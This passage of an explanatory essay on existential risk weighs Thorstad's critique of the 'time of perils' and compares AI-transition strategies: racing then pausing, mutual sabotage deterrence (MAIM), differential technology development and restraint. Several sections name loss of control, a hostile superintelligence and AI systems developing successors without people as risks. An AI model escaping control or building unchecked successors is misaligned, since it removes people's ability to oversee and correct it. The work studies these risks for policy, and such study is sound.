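He mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. If humanity faces a constant 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect only about four more centuries. At that rate, preventing a catastrophe now gains relatively little, because another will probably follow soon. If the risk stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life at today's value. If the risk stays at 20% for 20 centuries before falling, the same reduction is worth less than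 half a century.

With a 20% risk each century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries and almost no chance of surviving fifty. A plan to hold out until the danger passes therefore makes sense only if that happens fairly soon.

Thorstad thinks the usual explanations of why the danger would pass are too vague or too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce risk. If the world became perfectly united, a country with 5% of the world's people might care about the other 95% as well, which would make preventing extinction up to 20 times as important to it. Thorstad thinks this increase is far too small to produce the fall in risk that the argument requires.

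He takes the growth model more seriously but doubts that money can always buy safety. More workers cannot stop a large asteroid without a way to deflect it, and a deflection system could also push asteroids towards the Earth. Safety is also a global public good, so each country would like others to pay for it. He criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version because it treated consumption as the main source of risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology.

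Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model withstands his criticism. It answers part of the criticism, because technology itself raises the risk in this model. But they still assume that giving up consumption reduces risk fast enough and that the planner chooses well, and they acknowledge that bad policy could reverse their results. Aschenbrenner had warned in an early draft that catastrophe might be impossible to avert if research ran into rapidly diminishing returns. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of that work, advises readers not to change their views much because of it.

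Others look for a single change that would end the danger. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that dealing with one risk at a time will not be enough and challenges Thorstad's view of settling other planets. Distant settlements would help against a disaster confined to one planet, but much less against a hostile superintelligence that could travel between them.

Superintelligence might also end the danger, if it worked as its makers intended. Thorstad sets that possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many people who expect a time of perils also expect AI to end it. But they can't assume that it will. In the worked example, the 0.2% yearly risk counts against waiting only because a successful step ends it. If the risk would continue anyway, waiting under a reliable ban is clearly better, by 94%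 to 90% when only the risk of the step is counted.

### What a stable world might rest on

One candidate is the single world authority that Bostrom considered as a way to stabilise the world. It could act like the planner in the growth model. A later ban could also hold under it, even though today's cannot, because no state would be strong enough to defect. But the authority itself could be dangerous. Its risk would have to fall over time, because even a constant 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe or becoming an irreversible tyranny would mean about a 63% chance over a thousand years.

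Dominant defences would depend less on agreement. If vaccines and other cheap protection reliably defeated every weapon a small group could build, the world would not need to find every secret laboratory. But the defence would have to keep up with each new weapon, and Thorstad's asteroid example shows that a defensive system can create its own danger. There might also be no defence against some weapons, such as the black-hole recipe that Nielsen imagined.

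Durable cooperation would leave states independent but keep them from using or building the most dangerous weapons. This is the most familiar candidate, because nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war with one another for decades. The agreement would need constant repair as governments and technologies changed, but it would not have to be unbreakable. If it broke down once every 50 years and governments took a year to restore it, the world would be exposed about 2% of the time. Whether that is safe depends on what a defector could do in a year. The world could survive repeated breakdowns if its defences could hold out that long, but a single breakdown might end cooperation for good if a defector could gain permanent control in a month.

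## Plans for the transition that do not rest on a ban

No dominant defence or trustworthy world authority exists yet, so people who doubt that a ban could hold until one does have proposed other ways to survive the transition. A country could build a lead in the dangerous technology and use the time it gains to work on safety. Rivals could threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Researchers could try to finish protective technology before the weapons it protects against. A country with a lead could also try to convince its rivals that it would never use that lead to destroy them.

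Most recent work on these plans concerns AI. None of the plans requires a worldwide ban, but each still requires some actors to restrain others.

### Lead, then slow down

A developer far ahead of its rivals has more time to stop and fix a dangerous system than one with a rival close behind. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should therefore keep a large lead over China, so that it could give up part of that lead to do alignment research when AI began to improve itself rapidly. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI.

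Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a full version of the plan, which they call the US National Project. The government would take control of American AI development and perhaps merge the leading developers, which would lengthen their lead and give them more time. It would use export controls and better security to hold other countries back. The project would then use AI systems to automate AI research. The aim would be a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority no other country could resist, which the United States would use to control dangerous AI elsewhere. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and want a halt instead, so this is a critic's description.

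The plan depends most on whether the safety problem is small enough to solve before the lead runs out. In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can stop for about 12 months before its rival catches up. Barnett and Scher think the most important problems could take years or decades to solve. They also warn that developers in a hurry may overlook problems and so solve only the easiest ones.

However, there is a reasonable case for trying to reach advanced AI early, with time left for safety work. Bostrom argues that safety research may go faster once researchers have advanced systems to work with, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this argument even though they oppose racing. If it is right, a month of safety work late in development could be worth several months now.

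Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail:

- China might overtake it.
- Terrorists might obtain dangerous AI.
- Other countries might sabotage the project or go to war.
- Progress might stall.
- The developers might lose control of their AI.
- The AI might not produce a decisive advantage, for instance because an enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
- American officials might abuse their power, or be unable to use it.

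If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of avoiding them all. Some failures are much worse than others, though. A stalled project would waste money, while one that lost control of its AI might kill everyone.

### Why a lead can provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. They might choose a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping that Washington would not respond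 with nuclear weapons.

A country could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what it was building, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals expected to win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman find none of these very reassuring. The argument for racing assumes that rivals are well informed, the project would probably be too big to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader little time for safety.

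The same assumptions make an accident more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system might have enough power to end American democracy.

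This creates a trade-off. Suppose a short lead carries a 30% chance of losing control of the AI and a 5% chance of war, while a long lead cuts the first risk to 10% but raises the second to 25%. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 66.5% with the short lead and 67.5% with the long one, so the extra time for safety research would make the United States only slightly safer.

A defender of the plan could reply that the United States can keep a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman accept that distinction. But a general lead alone would not stop another country from building something dangerous, and China might not believe that the United States intended to stop short of superintelligence.

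The plan also relies on the leader to slow down when needed. Anthropic's current promise is a small example, since the company would delay a highly capable model only while it believed it had "a significant lead". Nobody outside an American national project could make it stop, and the people running it might have to give up their own power. After slowing down, they would also have to keep the runner-up from passing them, by agreement or by force.

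### Threatening to sabotage each other

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that rivals would sabotage a national project of this kind. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the halt, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped.

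Their alternative is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They would do so whether they expected the country to control its AI or lose control of it, since either outcome could destroy them. If every government knew this, none would try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a country that attacked first would be destroyed in return.

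The rivals would choose their responses from an *escalation ladder*, a series of steps from mild to severe that both sides understand in advance. The lowest step is spying, followed by covert sabotage that spoils a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and physical attacks on the same targets. The highest step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

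Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already the default because attacking a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. A country could bury its data centres, but building underground would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also interfere during construction. The standoff would not require a treaty at first, only a shared understanding of the situation.

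They do suggest ways to make deterrence by sabotage steadier. Governments could agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable. They could build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also fight chip smuggling, to keep chips from anyone the threat of sabotage would not deter.

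The threat of sabotage is weaker than the nuclear threat it is modeled on. A government that starts a nuclear war may lose its country, but one whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the money and time it spent. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to a government and it would lose 1 if its project were sabotaged. By the inequality used earlier for cheating on a ban, the chance of successful sabotage must exceed 10/11, or about 91%, to deter the attempt. If the response instead inflicted a loss of 30, any chance above 25% would be enough, but a response that severe could start a war, so the government might doubt that anyone would carry it out.

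Covert sabotage is also hard to distinguish from accidental failure, because training a large model often goes wrong for innocent reasons. This helps a saboteur avoid blame, but a developer who thinks the failure was bad luck will try again, and a developer whose model fails by accident may blame a foreign government.

### What rivals would have to see, and when

A government can sabotage only what it knows about. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see a good deal now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If a small amount of extra training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals might have no warning.

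Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival state spy on the project and damage it. Developers have good reasons to want the strongest security possible. Anthropic, for example, delayed its next model partly to protect it better against theft. If such measures also worked against foreign governments, they would make the standoff less stable.

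Rivals would also need to agree, at least tacitly, on which activities would trigger an attack. Barnett and Scher say that others must be able to monitor such a red line, and that it must correspond to what they fear. They suggest drawing the line at training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Astra shows how hard that line would be to use. OpenAI itself both defined the "Critical" level that the model might have reached and ran the tests. A foreign intelligence agency would have had to make its own judgement from whatever it could steal or overhear.

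A line based on AI doing AI research would be even less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They calculate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. But the human share of the work may shrink gradually, and a rival that waited for it to reach zero before acting might act too late.

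Sabotage must still come before the project becomes decisive. Suppose a government needs four months to discover a dangerous project, two to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. It can stop a project that takes 12 months to become decisive, but not one that takes six. If both countries keep building data centres during the standoff, the time available will probably shrink, as it does during a pause in Gan's model. Sabotage may also work less well each time, because the target repairs the weakness that let the attackers in. The strikes on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites had a similar drawback.

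Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could give themselves more time to respond by dismantling data centres or chip factories. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped warships, is a precedent. Countries could also let each other monitor their AI projects. But these measures would turn the standoff into something close to a verified halt, and they would require inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a moratorium because such inspections were lacking.

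Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades. They think countries that want the benefits of better AI will accept more inspections to avoid sabotage, and they mention off-switches that several governments would control together. So MAIM is best understood as a way to gain time for an agreement. It also does little about a danger that no government recognises. Two countries that no longer feared each other could still build an uncontrollable AI because they expected to profit from it.

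### Building the defence first

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, a policy of slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. The policy applies to more than AI. In biology, it would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective equipment while delaying research that could lead to weapons.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible installations, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decisions. But he expects somebody eventually to develop deadly technologies that are small, cheap and hard to monitor, even if they are banned. He therefore concentrates on speeding up protective technologies. These may alter the dangerous technology, as electronic locks on nuclear weapons do,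 reduce its harm without changing it, as seat belts do, or replace it, as solar power can replace coal.

Deliberate effort can make such technologies available sooner. Sandberg points out that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. Governments that paid for expensive early panels therefore helped make later ones cheap enough for everyone else.

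A protective technology such as a vaccine needs only one funder to make the right choice. Under the unilateralist's curse, a harmful discovery is likely to escape when many people can each release it. In the same way, a useful project is more likely to be funded when many funders can each act alone. If 20 foundations each have an independent 10% chance of funding a useful vaccine, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will. That foundation does not have to persuade the others or a foreign government.

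In a 2024 essay, Nielsen broadens the goal to "coceleration", which means speeding up safety along with capability. He argues that markets supply some kinds of safety well but neglect others. Companies have good reason to provide safety that their customers notice and will pay for, but much less reason to protect other people from a rare catastrophe, so that work needs other sources of money.

Sandberg gives the example of proposed vaccines that would spread among wild animals, carried by a contagious virus. They could stop a disease in animals before it reached people, and would be much cheaper than catching and injecting every animal. But the work involves engineering a virus to spread, and the same skills might help someone make a weapon. Sandberg would instead support ways of delivering the vaccine without a virus. If these were ready first, researchers would have less reason to develop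 the contagious version. This would not stop someone who wanted a weapon, but it would leave them less published research to copy.

### When is a technology defensive?

The contagious vaccine also shows how hard it is to sort safe technologies from dangerous ones beforehand. Its developers would sincerely describe it as protection against disease, someone worried about biological weapons might see it as a dangerous advance, and both could be right.

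Even experts with good reason to be careful have misjudged the military effects of new technology and research. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces scatter radar waves. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, claimed that it would make war impossible.

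Some defences are also threats. A system that could shoot down every incoming missile would protect the country that owned it, but it would also let that country attack without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues include such a system in their list of possible AI "superweapons". A vaccine doesn't usually pose this threat, but it would if a government reserved it for its own soldiers and then released the disease.

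Another reason AI alignment is difficult to classify is that the same research can make each system less dangerous while bringing more powerful ones closer. Sandberg treats alignment as a clear case for differential development, because powerful AI could be disastrous if it arrives before anyone can make it safe. Nielsen has argued, however, that practical alignment work also makes AI more useful to customers, which attracts investment and speeds up the whole field.

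Sandberg thinks people can judge a technology more reliably when its danger comes from a defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for them to observe its effects. Physicists could tell before anyone built an atomic bomb that it would be far more destructive than chemical explosives. Encryption that resists quantum computers is a good candidate for a protective technology, because developers already know that a large quantum computer could break most current encryption, and they can replace the old methods before anyone builds such a computer.

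The best objection to relying on this plan is that some weapons may have no adequate defence. Barnett and Scher doubt that protection can keep up in every field, and they expect biological weapons to be easier to make than to stop. Sandberg himself describes the approach as feasible in some fields but not all, and compares it to teaching cities to resist a siege, which is unlikely to abolish war.

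Slowing the dangerous technology is also a limited ban, and it faces the same difficulties as other bans. A country can fund vaccines on its own, but it needs the cooperation of others to delay a foreign weapons laboratory. If that laboratory works quickly enough, it may still finish before the protective work does.

### Promising not to use the lead

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for a way for the United States to lead in AI without frightening rivals into an attack. Under their strategy of *restraint*, the United States would show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. It could keep developing AI and gaining power, but it would limit how it used that power. Restraint is therefore a middle course between a race for dominance and a halt.

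In the model, a rival weighs the harm from a war now against the danger of waiting. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 15 units of harm, and American domination would do it 100. The rival is then better off attacking if it thinks the chance of domination is above 15%. A rival that is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power, and sees a 40% chance that Washington would abuse that power to dominate it, therefore attacks. To prevent the attack, Washington would have to lower the rival's estimate from 40% to 15%.

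Real governments would be less certain. Suppose the rival sees an 80% chance that AI can give any country overwhelming power and a 50% chance that the United States will get it first. The danger is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, and the United States need only lower the 40% to about 37%. Patell and Guest therefore think modest reassurance could be enough, even though complete reassurance may be impossible.

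Even modest reassurance is difficult, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Spending money to look peaceful doesn't solve the problem. Suppose domination is worth 50 to an aggressive government and it pays 10 now to reassure its rivals. Once it has overwhelming power, the 10 is gone whatever it does, so it still gains 50 by breaking its word. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise would work better, but it would have to be at least 50. Disapproval from other countries is unlikely to be that large a penalty, because a country that can dominate the world has little need of their goodwill. The leaders who made the promise may also leave office or change their minds.

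Patell and Guest propose combining several measures that would each be too weak alone. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, and give Congress more control over surprise attacks. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Engineers might also design weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, though an operator might fake an attack to set them off.

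The rival would still have to check that known American AI systems could not, or would not, help to dominate it, and that the United States had no secret ones. It would also need confidence that these systems would not help to build successors without the same limits. Checking all this could require inspections almost as intrusive as those needed to verify a halt. Restraint also addresses only the rival's fear of being dominated. If the rival expects the United States to lose control of its AI, American leaders' good intentions will not reassure it.

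Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is the best strategy, and they note that researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. But a US promise of restraint might not have to last indefinitely. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to trust the United States only until then.

### What each plan needs from rivals

| Plan | What rivals must do | How long it must work | How it could end | What is hard to enforce |
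|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lead, then slow down** | Stay behind and not attack | Until the leader can build the technology safely | The leader controls dangerous AI elsewhere, or trades its lead for an agreement | The leader's decision to slow down, then limits on everyone else |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Stay visible and vulnerable, and respond to threats | Until inspections can replace sabotage | An agreement with inspections | A red line that a secret or fast project may cross unnoticed |
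| **Defence first** | Little while others build defences, but they must help delay the weapons | Until people have deployed the defence, and again for each new weapon | Defences reliably defeat attacks, if physics and cost allow | The delay of dangerous research |
| **Restraint** | Believe the promise and not attack | Until rivals catch up or can defend themselves | A new balance of power or a settlement | The promise, once the leader has overwhelming power |

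The plans can reinforce one another. Restraint would make a lead less alarming, and a lead could give governments time to deploy defences. But some also conflict. A leader needs tight security to keep its lead, while a sabotage standoff needs security loose enough for rivals to get in. Better protection against cyberattacks would make hospitals and power grids safer, but it could also shield a dangerous AI project from sabotage.

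Protective technology is the safest place to start, because a country can begin alone and the work keeps some value if the other plans fail. A stock of vaccines would still be useful after a standoff collapsed, whereas a lead disappears once a rival catches up. But protective technology can be slow to deploy. If governments need six years to deploy a defence and the leader can pause for only one, the defence will arrive too late unless an agreement or threat extends the pause by another five.
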